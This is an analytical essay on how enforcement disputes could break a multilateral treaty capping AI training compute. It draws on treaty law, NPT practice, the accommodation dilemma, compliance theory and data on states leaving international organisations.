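# How Disputes over Enforcement Can Break a Multilateral AI Treaty

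## Review conferences, enforcement disputes and kinds of walkout

An enforcement dispute is a disagreement among the parties to a treaty over how hard to press a member that has broken it. Suppose forty states have agreed to cap the computing power that anyone on their territory may use to train an AI model, and inspectors find one state well over the cap. About half of the others want sanctions. The rest fear that sanctions will push the offender out of the treaty and end inspections of its data centres. The parties must take a position at a conference in three months, where any one of them, including the offender, can block a text by objecting. No treaty of this kind is in force, but states have had much the same argument over older agreements, from the League of Nations to the nuclear treaties.

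Enforcement is any penalty that the other parties impose on a state for breaking the treaty, from public blame to sanctions or force. The enforcing states are the parties that accuse another party, the accused state, of a violation and want to punish or correct it. The enforcing states can take a firm stand by refusing the accused state's demands and penalizing its conduct, or they can accommodate it by meeting some or all of its demands with little or no penalty.

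### What a review conference can decide

A review conference is a periodic meeting where a treaty's parties judge how the treaty is working and decide what to do next. The parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, hold one every five years. Hartwell and Spilman (2026) point out in *The False Binary* that Article VIII.3 of the treaty sets the purpose, "to review the operation of this Treaty", but prescribes no written outcome. The parties have nonetheless tried every time to adopt a final text by consensus, which means it passes only if no party objects. The conference president submits the last draft on the final day, according to VCDNP (2023), a research centre in Vienna. An objection at that point leaves almost no time to revise the text.

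States disagree about how far such a document binds them. Stoiber's *The Evolution of NPT Review Conference Final Documents, 1975–2000* (2003) records that, at a preparatory meeting that year, Cuba regarded certain language in the 2000 final document as binding on all parties, while the United States did not consider itself bound by every statement in it. Stoiber saw both a legal and a political side to these texts. The legal side rests on Article 31 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement on how states make, interpret and end treaties. Under that article, a later agreement among the parties about what a treaty means counts towards its interpretation, so a consensus text can help to settle a disputed reading. But Article VIII.3 of the NPT gives the conference no power to impose sanctions or expel a member.

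Standing executive bodies, which can take up cases between conferences, usually act on particular breaches. For the NPT, these are the UN Security Council and the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear sites. Stoiber found that many parties were uncomfortable with examining compliance in detail at review conferences and preferred to leave it to those two bodies. However, the 2000 review conference's final document did include language on Iraq and North Korea.

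An amendment conference, by contrast, is held to change the treaty itself. Under the default rule in Article 40 of the Vienna Convention, every party may join in negotiating an amendment, but the amendment does not bind a party that does not agree to it. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, the enforcing states therefore cannot use an amendment to impose new duties on an accused state without its consent.

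A treaty can also give one of its conferences the power to make a specific binding decision. The NPT originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its parties had to decide on an extension. They determined, without a vote, that a majority supported extending it indefinitely, so the treaty remains in force. The same conference failed to agree on a final declaration.

A failed conference leaves the treaty in force, and its prohibitions and inspections continue as before. Under Article 42 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty ends only through its own provisions or those of the Convention, and neither the NPT nor the Convention makes failure to agree on a final document a ground for termination. By Hartwell and Spilman's count, the NPT's parties have agreed on a substantive final document only four times, in 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010; otherwise the conference issues a procedural report. VOV World's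 *International community commends Vietnam's chairmanship of 11th NPT Review Conference* reports that the 2026 conference was the third in a row to end without a final document. The damage is political and hard to measure. After the 2022 failure, LCNP (2022), a lawyers' group that works for nuclear disarmament, judged that very little had been lost in concrete terms, and called the effect on the treaty's legitimacy "somewhat imponderable" but certainly not positive.

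### Four kinds of walkout

News reports use "walkout" for anything from a state's absence from a meeting to its withdrawal from a treaty. In this section, the word covers four separate acts, and a government that confuses them can badly misjudge how much trouble the treaty is in.

| Act | What the state does | Is it still a party? | Does it still owe its obligations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the room | Its delegates quit a session or the whole conference | Yes | Yes |
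| Blocking the outcome | It stays and objects, so that no text passes | Yes | Yes |
| Suspending obligations | It stops carrying out some or all of its duties but keeps its membership | Yes | Not during the suspension, if it has a lawful ground; otherwise yes, and it is in breach |
| Withdrawing | It gives notice that it is ending its membership | Until the withdrawal takes effect | Until the withdrawal takes effect |

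Walking out can help the enforcing states, because an absent delegation cannot object and the others may be able to adopt a text without it, depending on the rules of procedure. A state that wants to stop a text is better off staying to block it. Blocking does not change the force of earlier final documents, but it can weaken a legal position. Stoiber warned that if some parties seek consensus on an interpretation and fail, others may treat the failure as evidence that the interpretation lacks support.

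A state may lawfully suspend a treaty only if the treaty allows it, all the parties consent, or one of the special grounds in the Vienna Convention applies, such as another party's serious breach. Under Article 72, the state need not perform the treaty towards the parties concerned while the suspension lasts. The rest of their legal relationship continues, and the state must avoid acts that would obstruct the treaty's resumption. A government that stops performing without a lawful basis violates the treaty, even if it calls the move a suspension.

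"Suspension" can also mean a punishment that an international organisation imposes on a member. The political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, writing in Good Authority in 2026, count 101 such cases between 1939 and 2022. In a walkout, the state itself decides to stop carrying out its duties while keeping its seat.

Withdrawal is the legal act by which a state ends its membership, usually after a notice period. Once it takes effect, the state owes nothing further under the treaty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, however, it remains answerable for earlier violations (Article 70) and keeps any duty it has under other international law (Article 43). The remaining parties stay bound to one another even if their number falls below the minimum required for the treaty to enter into force, unless the treaty provides otherwise (Article 55). One departure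 therefore does not normally end a multilateral treaty in law, but the remaining states may lose their reasons for staying.

A state can also defeat enforcement by withdrawing within the rules. In *Exiting Treaties*, the legal scholar Helfer (2005) recounts how Germany, Italy, Japan and several other members used their right to leave the League of Nations in the decade before the Second World War, and so avoided even its mild sanctions. Helfer argues that exit and breach should be treated separately because a state that leaves by the rules faces different penalties and a different loss of reputation from one that cheats. A public withdrawal at least exposes the state to scrutiny that it could avoid by violating the treaty in secret.

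### The law of leaving

States seldom leave treaties, but they do so often enough that drafters should plan for it. Helfer's *Terminating Treaties* (2012) summarises data recording 1,546 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004. These withdrawals were from only 191 of 5,416 treaties, or about eight for each treaty that lost a member. Helfer interprets this to mean that a few agreements turned out badly and several states left them.

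Arms control treaties commonly contain a "supreme interests" clause. Under the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, each side could withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had "jeopardized its supreme interests". The NPT has a similar clause. A state withdrawing under such a clause must name the events, which requires more than the usual two- or three-paragraph letter, but it decides for itself whether they are grave enough. An accused state could arguably cite the sanctions against it as the extraordinary event.

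The notice period is the time between announcing a withdrawal and its taking legal effect, most often six or twelve months. During that time the departing state remains bound by the treaty and responsible for any breach it commits. A state that ignores the treaty's conditions for leaving remains a party. Helfer sees these rules as a deterrent to opportunistic exits, in which a state quits and immediately does what the treaty forbade. Under Article 68 of the Vienna Convention, a state may revoke its notice at any time before it takes effect, so the notice period also gives a government time to bargain for concessions and then stay.

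Article 54 of the Convention lets a party leave a treaty under the treaty's own exit clause, or at any time if all the parties consent. Under Article 56, a party to a treaty with no exit clause may withdraw only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. In a 2010 study of 142 treaties, cited by Helfer, 60 per cent of the treaties had an exit clause, but more than half of the security agreements lacked one.

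Lawyers have never agreed on which treaties imply a right to leave. In 1963 Humphrey Waldock, reporting to the UN's International Law Commission, proposed a list of treaties that would continue indefinitely, including disarmament treaties. The drafters disagreed over the list, and Article 56 was the compromise. Practice is also mixed. In 1997 North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Secretary-General rejected the withdrawal, and North Korea resumed reporting under the covenant in 2000. But von Borzyskowski and Vabulas write in Good Authority that they know of no international organisation that has refused to let a member leave. Omitting the exit clause from an AI treaty would probably strengthen the legal case against a departing state but give the other members no practical way to keep it in.

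The rule most relevant to an enforcement dispute is Article 60, on material breach, which it defines as an unlawful repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. The other parties may respond by suspending or terminating the treaty, either towards the violator or altogether, but only if they are unanimous. The accused state has no say, but any other party friendly to it can block the response.

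If the other parties do not agree unanimously on a response, each can act only for itself. A party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. This remedy suits arms control poorly, because any weapon that party then builds outside the limits threatens every state, not just the violator. If one party's breach radically changes the position of all the others, any of them may suspend the treaty for itself, and a treaty capping dangerous AI would arguably meet that test. A divided membership can therefore suspend the limits one state at a time, but Article 60 does not let a majority impose a collective penalty. Drafters can write their own provisions on breach into a treaty, and Article 60 leaves those intact.

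Enforcing states that accommodate a breach for long enough may also lose the right to invoke it. Under Article 45, a state can no longer invoke a breach if it knew of the breach and acquiesced by its conduct in the treaty's continuation.

Article 62 allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations still to be performed. A state cannot rely on a change that its own breach caused. International law construes such claims narrowly, as Helfer's earlier article notes. A party to an AI treaty might cite a sudden jump in capabilities, but it would struggle to call this unforeseen, since rapid progress was the reason for the treaty.

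A state that invokes breach or changed circumstances must notify the others in writing, give its reasons and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months for objections. If another state objects and they find no solution within twelve months, either side can start conciliation. The conciliation commission then has twelve months to report, and its conclusions are not binding. The full procedure can last more than two years. According to Helfer, it is an open question how far the Convention's exit rules apply as customary law, and therefore to states outside the Convention.

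### International AI agreements as of December 2026

No treaty in force sets enforceable limits on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, has produced a binding framework convention meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it has not taken effect. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories, among them the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, and one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026. Eunews reported that the convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. Even in force, it would not cap AI development. It exempts national security systems and lets each party choose how to cover private companies.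 Javadi criticised both features in 2024 in *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us about global AI governance*.

The United States and China have so far agreed on little about AI beyond holding talks. At a Washington summit in September 2026, they agreed on a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue for November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen in November to keep humans involved in major military decisions made with AI, but neither side explained how that would work. The UN has a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but neither can override a government. Analysts at Chatham House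 think enforceable agreements are currently politically untenable for both countries, because the United States sees no reason to constrain its own industry by treaty and China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. There are also talks on autonomous weapons, which had their own conference in November 2026, and a draft agreement on superintelligence that remains a proposal.

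## The choice between a firm stand and accommodation

Treaty members who agree that a violation has occurred may still disagree about which response is riskier. A firm stand can drive the accused state out, and the others then lose the benefits of its membership. Accommodation can keep it in, but other governments may conclude that breaking the rules benefits the violator. *Public opinion on foreign policy responses to non-cooperation* (Walter 2026) calls this the "accommodation dilemma". Stefanie Walter, a political scientist at the University of Zurich, developed the framework with several co-authors. Much of the evidence for it comes from disputes with the European Union (EU), so applying it to arms control requires some care.

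### How the dilemma arises

The enforcing states have to compare two losses. The first is the cooperation that would end if the accused state refused to back down, which in an arms treaty means its restraint and the inspectors' access to its sites. This loss is larger when the accused state is powerful, when the quarrel could spread to trade or other subjects, and when the damage would recur every year.

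The other loss comes from contagion, where one state's challenge makes another's more likely. The danger is greater when a concession would leave the accused state clearly better off than before, when many members share its grievance, and when politicians in those countries are ready to follow its example. It also depends on the accused state's strength, because if a weak state wins concessions, nearly every other member can expect to do as well, whereas a small state can infer little about its own chances from a concession to a great power.

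The framework predicts that the members will let the matter pass when neither the lost cooperation nor the contagion would be large. If one loss clearly outweighs the other, they will avoid the larger one, either accommodating the challenger to keep its cooperation or refusing its demand to prevent contagion. When both losses are large, the members face a dilemma. They should begin with a firm stand, hoping that the challenger will drop its demand, and make exceptions only in the few areas where a rupture would hurt them most.

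### Fourteen referendums

Walter and a Zurich colleague tested these predictions on fourteen referendums in which voters rejected some form of international cooperation. Between 1972 and 2019, countries held 81 referendums on international institutions, and about a third went against cooperation. The researchers chose six votes to renegotiate, defy or leave an existing arrangement, five against deepening one and three against joining one. They scored each vote from 1 (low) to 3 (high) for the cooperation at risk and for the risk of contagion, then classified how the other states responded.

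| Referendum | Cooperation at risk | Contagion risk | Response of the other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark 1992, Maastricht Treaty | 3.0 | 2.1 | Accommodation |
| France 2005, EU constitution | 3.0 | 1.9 | Accommodation |
| Ireland 2008, Lisbon Treaty | 2.9 | 2.1 | Accommodation |
| Ireland 2001, Nice Treaty | 2.4 | 2.0 | Accommodation |
| Switzerland 1992, European Economic Area | 2.2 | 1.9 | Accommodation |
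| Greenland 1982, leaving the European Community | 2.0 | 1.9 | Accommodation |
| Iceland 2010, bank debt | 1.0 | 2.5 | Limited accommodation |
| Norway 1994, joining the EU | 1.9 | 1.9 | Passive |
| Switzerland 1986, joining the UN | 1.1 | 1.5 | Passive |
| Netherlands 2016, EU agreement with Ukraine | 1.8 | 2.3 | Mild firm stand |
| Iceland 2011, bank debt | 1.0 | 2.5 | Firm stand |
| Switzerland 2014, immigration | 2.5 | 2.9 | Firm stand |
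| Greece 2015, bailout terms | 2.8 | 2.8 | Firm stand |
| United Kingdom 2016, leaving the EU | 3.0 | 2.6 | Firm stand |

The cases mostly fit the pattern. The other states accommodated the challenger when they had more to lose from a rupture than from imitation, and they refused in all three cases where both scores were high. The clearest exception is Iceland's first referendum, in 2010. Britain and the Netherlands wanted Iceland to repay what they had spent compensating depositors in a failed Icelandic bank, and they softened their terms after the vote even though other debtors might have copied Iceland. The two researchers suggest that they did so because their legal claim was weak. A European court ruled for Iceland in 2013.

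The Swiss vote of 2014 is the closest of the fourteen to an enforcement dispute. Swiss voters narrowly approved immigration quotas that conflicted with Switzerland's agreement with the EU on free movement of people. A "guillotine clause" allowed the EU to respond to a breach by ending a whole set of other agreements. Switzerland at first broke its commitments by declining to extend free movement to citizens of Croatia, a new EU member. The EU refused to negotiate a compromise and shut Switzerland out of its Horizon 2020 research programme and its Erasmus student exchanges. The Swiss government eventually applied the new restrictions only to people from outside the EU and its close partners, and the agreements survived.

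A similar stance did not keep Britain in the EU. After the 2016 referendum, the British government wanted to keep broad access to the EU's single market while shedding obligations such as free movement. The 27 remaining members refused, often citing the risk that others would want the same terms. Even when talks nearly collapsed, as they did several times, the 27 made no major concessions. They were flexible mainly over Northern Ireland, where a rupture risked renewed civil conflict. After Britain left, the two sides cooperated considerably less.

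Switzerland and Greece, the two states that backed down, were weaker than Britain and depended more on what the others could withhold. Three cases cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that a firm stand is least reliable against the states whose departure would do the most damage. Accommodation has also caused problems later. After the 1992 vote, the EU gave Switzerland tailor-made agreements, expecting them to lead to membership. Switzerland never joined, and opponents of the EU elsewhere came to cite the Swiss arrangement as a model.

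The study explains how institutions respond, but not whether they respond well. The researchers also scored events whose outcomes they already knew, and their account is inconsistent about which of the two Irish votes met with strong accommodation and which with weak. The study has more serious limits as a guide to arms control. All fourteen votes took place in Europe or Greenland, and none was about weapons. The challenges were public, whereas a government that breaks an arms limit will usually hide or deny it, so the other parties must first argue about the facts. Leaving the EU also did not make a state a military threat to its former partners. When a state leaves an arms treaty, others may follow because they feel less safe, regardless of what they have learned about concessions. A firm stand that drives one state out could therefore start the contagion that its supporters hoped to prevent.

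### The choice as a formula

A simple formula makes the comparison explicit. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real treaty. Let *p* be the chance that the accused state leaves if the others stand firm, and *L* the other states' loss if it does. Let *c* be the loss from the concession itself, *q* the chance that other states imitate the challenge, and *K* the damage if they do.

Expected cost of a firm stand = *pL*

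Expected cost of accommodation = *c* + *qK*

A firm stand is better when *pL* is less than *c* + *qK*, which means *p* is below (*c* + *qK*)/*L*. Suppose the other states would lose 40 if the accused state left, 5 by making the concession, and a further 40 if imitation followed, which has a 30 per cent chance. The expected loss from accommodation is then 5 + 0.3 × 40 = 17. Dividing 17 by 40 gives 0.425, so the enforcing states should stand firm if they think the chance of departure is below 42.5 per cent and accommodate if they think it is higher.

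The threshold depends considerably on the assumptions. If the chance of imitation doubles to 60 per cent, the expected loss from accommodation is 29, and a firm stand is worthwhile up to a 72.5 per cent chance of departure. If the accused state matters twice as much, so that its departure would mean a loss of 80, the threshold falls to about 21 per cent. The loss from the concession itself deserves particular attention in a treaty on dangerous technology, because it includes the harm from the violation that the other states agree to tolerate. If that loss were 30 instead of 5, the expected loss from accommodation would be 42, more than the loss if the accused state were certain to leave.

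Two governments can agree on every number except *p*, the chance of departure, and still disagree about what to do. In the original example, a government that puts the chance at 30 per cent expects a loss of 12 from a firm stand and prefers to stand firm. One that puts it at 50 per cent expects a loss of 20 and would rather accommodate. The disagreement is hard to settle because the accused state gains by exaggerating its readiness to leave.

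The formula assumes that a successful firm stand has no downsides and that a state that gets its way will stay in the treaty. In practice, that state may return with new demands. The formula also treats the enforcing states as a single actor, but they do not act as one in the disputes that break treaties.

### A divided coalition

Suppose a treaty has ten parties besides the accused state. Each can inflict a loss of 2 on that state, for instance by restricting trade, and the state gains 12 by continuing its violation. If seven parties act, the loss is 14. Continuing would leave the state 2 worse off, so it yields. If only six act, the loss is 12, which only cancels the gain.

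Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argue that an effective punishment must hurt the violator at least as much as the violation benefits it. In this example, the punishment must hurt more than that, because a government that loses nothing on balance by continuing has no reason to accept the embarrassment of backing down.

Suppose applying the penalty imposes a loss of 1 on each enforcing state. Seven enforcers would lose 7 in total and secure compliance, but six lose 6 and the violation continues. If the accused state remains in the treaty, it has taken its concession without anyone's consent, and potential imitators have seen that the penalty is bearable. On the earlier figures, the group then loses 17. If the accused state leaves, the group loses 40. With a 30 per cent chance of departure, the expected loss is 0.7 × 17 +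 0.3 × 40 = 23.9, and the loss from applying the penalty brings the total to about 30. Open accommodation would have meant a loss of 17. The absence of a single enforcer therefore changes a firm stand from the option with by far the smallest loss to the one with by far the largest.

Governments rarely know in advance how many others will act. If each of the ten joins with a probability of 70 per cent, independently of the rest, the chance of getting at least seven is about 65 per cent. The expected loss from attempting a firm stand is about 15, slightly lower than that from accommodation. If the probability falls to 60 per cent, the chance of getting seven drops to 38 per cent and the expected loss rises to about 21. A modest drop in confidence among the members can make a firm stand unwise, even though nothing about the accused state has changed. Real governments also watch one another,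 so doubts about one member's resolve may spread to the rest.

The number of members that enforce a treaty matters less when they have unequal power. If one of ten members supplies something that the accused state cannot buy elsewhere, its participation may matter more than that of the other nine. Downs and colleagues suspect that effective enforcement often happens without perfectly coordinated action by every party. A few states that control the supply of specialized chips might be able to enforce a treaty on advanced AI without the rest, but the treaty would then depend on those few staying united.

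Coalitions divide partly because the costs of a firm stand fall unevenly. Walter cites research showing that higher energy prices after the Western sanctions on Russia reduced support for those sanctions in Germany and Poland. During the Brexit talks, people in regions more exposed to a disorderly British exit were more willing to compromise. Coalitions also divide because some people do not see contagion as a loss. Opponents of the EU in other member states largely favoured concessions to Britain, because the precedent would make it easier for their own countries to leave.

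Walter's survey experiments covered seven real disputes: sanctions on Russia, as seen in Hungary, Sweden and Finland; Turkey's blocking of Swedish and Finnish entry into NATO; and British and Swiss attempts to gain privileged access to the EU's market. Respondents who read about the risk of encouraging others were less willing to compromise than those who read about the costs of a harsh response. When both dangers were significant, opinions were weaker, though concern for reputation tended to outweigh concern about costs.

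These effects appeared only among people who saw the other state's conduct as uncooperative and regarded both kinds of consequence as harmful. Public pressure may therefore favour a firm stand mainly in countries that accept the accusation. Inspectors under an AI treaty might have to infer a violation from power use or chip records, so members could split over the evidence before they had discussed penalties.

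### Management or enforcement

Some scholars think this arithmetic rests on a mistaken view of how violations happen. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that states often fall short of a treaty without having calculated that cheating would benefit them. The wording may be unclear, the government may lack the means to comply, or social and economic conditions may have changed. If so, the sensible response is to find out what went wrong and help correct it. Downs and colleagues call this the "managerial" school and list its main remedies: better procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more transparency.

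Chayes and Chayes adopt the working assumption that states generally tend to comply with treaties. They doubt that anyone can measure the rate of compliance, since anyone counting would have to decide, for example, how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. But they give reasons for finding the assumption plausible. Governments have limited time for decisions, so they do not constantly recalculate the value of every treaty. Officials follow established rules by habit, and anyone who proposes an outright violation has to persuade the others. States also negotiate treaties to suit their interests in the first place.

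They regard sanctions as "costly, difficult to mobilize, and of doubtful efficacy", and note that governments seldom use them. They also think a treaty needs only a level of compliance that its parties find acceptable, given what it is meant to protect, even if that falls short of perfect obedience.

Downs and colleagues agree with the managerial school that compliance is generally good and enforcement is rare, but they draw a different conclusion. They compare the managerial school's reasoning to that of a school board member who attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut its orchestras' rehearsals. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so the board member decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have chosen easier music. Governments likewise choose which treaties to sign, and if they avoid those that would need enforcement, a record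 of high compliance will reveal little about how they would behave under a demanding treaty.

A treaty's depth can be defined as the extent to which it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In one model of a tariff treaty, each of two states does best in the short run by keeping its own tariffs high while the other lowers them, but both are better off if both cut than if neither does. Without a treaty, tariffs stand at 100 per cent. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to uphold a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty, so the necessary punishment gets longer. Even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

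American arms control after 1945 gives this argument some support, since treaties that asked for little were easy to keep. The 1972 interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze the number of land-based missile launchers at existing levels but let both sides improve their weapons. The second agreement, in 1979, would have allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent.

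Later agreements were deeper. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles eliminated a whole class of weapons, and the first strategic arms reduction treaty cut the warheads it covered by about 40 per cent. Downs and colleagues concede that these are exceptions, but add that the Soviet Union was collapsing at the time, so it is hard to say what either side would have built without a treaty.

The main example given of a deep arms agreement with weak enforcement is the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited the size of warships. The treaty allowed countries to convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but two American carriers were closer to 36,000. A Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by a fifth. Unclear terms explain some of the disputes, such as the one over what counted as a naval base, but they don't explain why governments knowingly built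 ships that were too large. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those that officials knew about or suspected. Better inspection would not have helped much if nobody was willing to act on the findings.

One success of the managerial approach also involved penalties. From 1954 to 1978, international limits on oil discharges from tankers at sea had little effect. A new agreement then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which inspectors could easily check, and compliance became almost perfect. The managerial school credits the gain in transparency. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Visible violations and credible penalties worked together, and their effects cannot be separated in this case.

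A treaty can be enforced without a written list of sanctions. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai cites work by Downs and colleagues as showing that the expectation of punishment for a dramatic breach helped uphold some American–Soviet arms agreements that had no formal enforcement provisions. But each superpower could punish the other by itself, whereas in a treaty with many parties the threat may depend on a coalition, which makes it less believable.

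The two schools are partly describing different violations. A party to an AI treaty might exceed a computing limit because a company misreported its chips or because the rule did not foresee a new training method. Sanctions would be a poor first response to such a violation and could push a cooperative government towards leaving the treaty. But if a party secretly trains a forbidden model for military advantage, technical assistance will not remove its reason for cheating.

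The argument of Downs and colleagues applies more strongly as the gain from cheating grows. In the ten-state example, if the gain rises from 12 to 20, the penalty from all ten members together only matches it. If the parties cannot impose a heavier penalty, they have to reduce the gain, for instance by detecting violations sooner, or settle for a shallower treaty.

The evidence does not prove the enforcement school right. Downs and colleagues acknowledge that strongly enforced treaties are rare, so they could not directly test whether deeper agreements survive better with stronger penalties. They also grant that new ideas, technologies and prices have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. In trade, they point out, penalties stay low partly because leaders expect to sometimes want to break the rules themselves, so they prefer penalties that prevent constant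 cheating but permit an occasional lapse. Governments drafting an AI treaty could have the same motive, especially if each hoped to keep the option of racing ahead.

### A longer future and harder bargaining

An enforcement dispute is also a negotiation, because a state that threatens to quit unless the others relax their demands is trying to change the terms of its membership, whatever it says about the original accusation. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) studies how such bargaining interacts with enforcement. In its model, two states first bargain over which of two agreements to adopt. They prefer different ones, but both would accept either over no agreement. Each holds out for its preferred agreement until one concedes, and the delay hurts both. They then have to keep the agreement, although each could gain for a while by secretly breaking it. If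 either detects a breach, cooperation ends permanently.

An agreement is enforceable in this model if, for each state,

*r*Δ ≤ ln[(*a* + *k*)/(*a* − *v*)]

where *r* is the rate at which the state discounts the future, Δ is the time the other side needs to detect and answer a breach, *a* is what the state gains per year while cheating undetected, *k* is its yearly cost when cooperation has broken down, and *v* is the yearly value it gets from the agreement. (Fearon uses other letters for the last two.) The condition is easier to meet when states care more about the future, when detection is quicker and when a breakdown would hurt more. A larger gain from cheating makes it harder to meet.

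Invented numbers can illustrate how much the gain from cheating matters. With *r* at 10 per cent a year, *k* at 1 and *v* at 0.5, an agreement in which cheating brings 2 a year survives if the other side can detect and answer a breach within about seven years. If cheating brings 10 a year, the limit falls to about a year and a half. A treaty with large gains from cheating therefore needs fast detection and response. If its members spend two years arguing about penalties, they in effect give the violator two more years of those gains.

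Many scholars had concluded that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with one another for a long time, since each has more to lose from retaliation. Fearon agrees that a long future makes agreements easier to enforce. But it also makes both sides hold out longer for better terms, because the winner enjoys those terms for longer and the losses from delay are smaller by comparison.

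The model gives a formula for the expected delay when neither side concedes at once. For example, one state might value one agreement at 0.7 and the other at 0.3, while its opponent values them the other way round, and each might lose 1 a year without an agreement. The average delay would then be about a year and a half at a discount rate of 10 per cent, and nearly eight years at 2 per cent.

Under Fearon's model, a treaty its members expect to last for decades may be easier to enforce in principle but harder to repair after a breach. Both the enforcing states and the accused state know that the settlement will set the terms for a long time, so each has reason to wait for the other to give way. The delay is dangerous if the accused state has suspended inspections. But the model has only two states and two possible agreements. Real negotiators can often find a compromise between the extremes,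 although coalitions with many members may struggle to agree on a new offer.

Relative power affects what the parties can enforce. In Fearon's model, a state that would lose little from a breakdown is less willing to abide by terms that disadvantage it. This suggests that a country with a clear lead in AI would be the hardest to hold to strict limits, because it would expect to do comparatively well in an unrestricted race. The others could offer it better terms, but these would give the weaker parties more reason to cheat.

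An AI treaty might also lack the long future that makes retaliation effective. If a government believed that a two- or three-year lead would give it a lasting advantage over its rivals, it would care little about the cooperation it might lose in the following decade, and the prospect of sanctions that took a year to organize would hardly deter it. Patient bargaining would not help the enforcing states either, since the accused state could use the time to build its lead.

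## Which states leave, and whether strict enforcement drives them out

Whether to stand firm or accommodate an accused state depends heavily on how likely that state is to leave. Political scientists' records of more than a century of departures from international organisations can help estimate this. States rarely carry out a threat to leave, and those that do tend to have drifted away from the other members. Researchers disagree about whether powerful institutions lose more members, but their results suggest that majority voting is a likelier cause of departures than strict enforcement.

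### Leaving as a bargaining move

In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, a policy brief for the United Nations University, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) argue that states usually leave an organisation in the hope of changing it. The founding members agree on rules that balance their interests at the time, but as their power and aims shift, the rules no longer suit some of them. A dissatisfied member can push for change from inside through its vote, its financial contributions and private diplomacy, but this often fails.

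*Exit from International Organizations* (2025) uses the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "voice" and "exit". It describes exit as a kind of brinkmanship that states turn to when voice has failed. The other members then face the accommodation dilemma.

The United States used this tactic successfully in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail. It objected to the rates postal services pay one another for delivering foreign mail, which it thought unfairly favoured China and some other countries. *United States Remains in the Universal Postal Union* (2020) recounts that the United States gave a year's notice of withdrawal in 2018, then cancelled it after the members adopted a new system eleven months later.

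Britain had less success at UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture organisation. *International Authority, Democracies, and Exit from International Organizations* (Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild, 2021) describes several attempts by British delegates to change how UNESCO financed and distributed its projects. A majority of members rejected the proposals, and Britain left in 1985.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas estimate in Good Authority that the desire to negotiate change motivated about two-thirds of withdrawals. An accused state that threatens to leave a treaty is therefore probably still bargaining, but the other members can't assume this. A government that secretly wants to escape the limits could make the same threat and attach demands it knows the others will refuse.

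Leaving harms a state even if it dislikes the organisation. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that firms that rate political risk are more likely to downgrade a country after it leaves. Other governments become less willing to sign treaties with it, and it is less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. A state that too often threatens to leave also loses credibility. These consequences help explain why governments use the tactic sparingly.

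### How often states carry out their threats

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas started from a standard list of 534 intergovernmental organisations, each with a founding treaty, at least three member states and a secretariat. There is no central register of departures, so they searched news databases and added to the results from archives, organisations' websites, inquiries to staff and academic publications.

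They found 488 exits between 1914 and 2022, of which 387 were voluntary withdrawals and the rest suspensions. That is three or four withdrawals a year worldwide. The number has not risen over time, even though there are now far more organisations to leave. The withdrawals involved 127 countries but only 90 organisations, and more than four-fifths of organisations never had a member withdraw.

States carry out only about one in ten of their threats to withdraw. The enforcing states still cannot safely ignore the rest, because although some were bluffs, others worked. After President Trump threatened in 2018 to take the United States out of NATO, for example, other members sped up their planned increases in defence spending, and the United States stayed.

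The formula for choosing between standing firm and giving way uses the chance that a state will leave *if the others refuse its demands*, which can be much higher than one in ten. Suppose states made 100 threats to leave and carried out 10. If the other members gave way in 40 cases, and none of those states left, then 10 of the 60 states that were refused left, or about 17 per cent. If the others gave way in 80 cases, then 10 of the 20 left, or 50 per cent. In the earlier example, standing firm made sense only if the chance of departure was below 42.5 per cent. The same record of threats could therefore support either policy, depending on how often the other members gave way.

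About half of the states that withdraw from an international organisation later return, as do almost 80 per cent of suspended states. The United States left UNESCO under President Reagan and returned in 2003, after the organisation had cut its budget and overhauled its hiring. The US government also wanted international support for the Iraq war. It left again in 2018, returned in 2023 and has since announced that it will leave a third time, on 31 December 2026.

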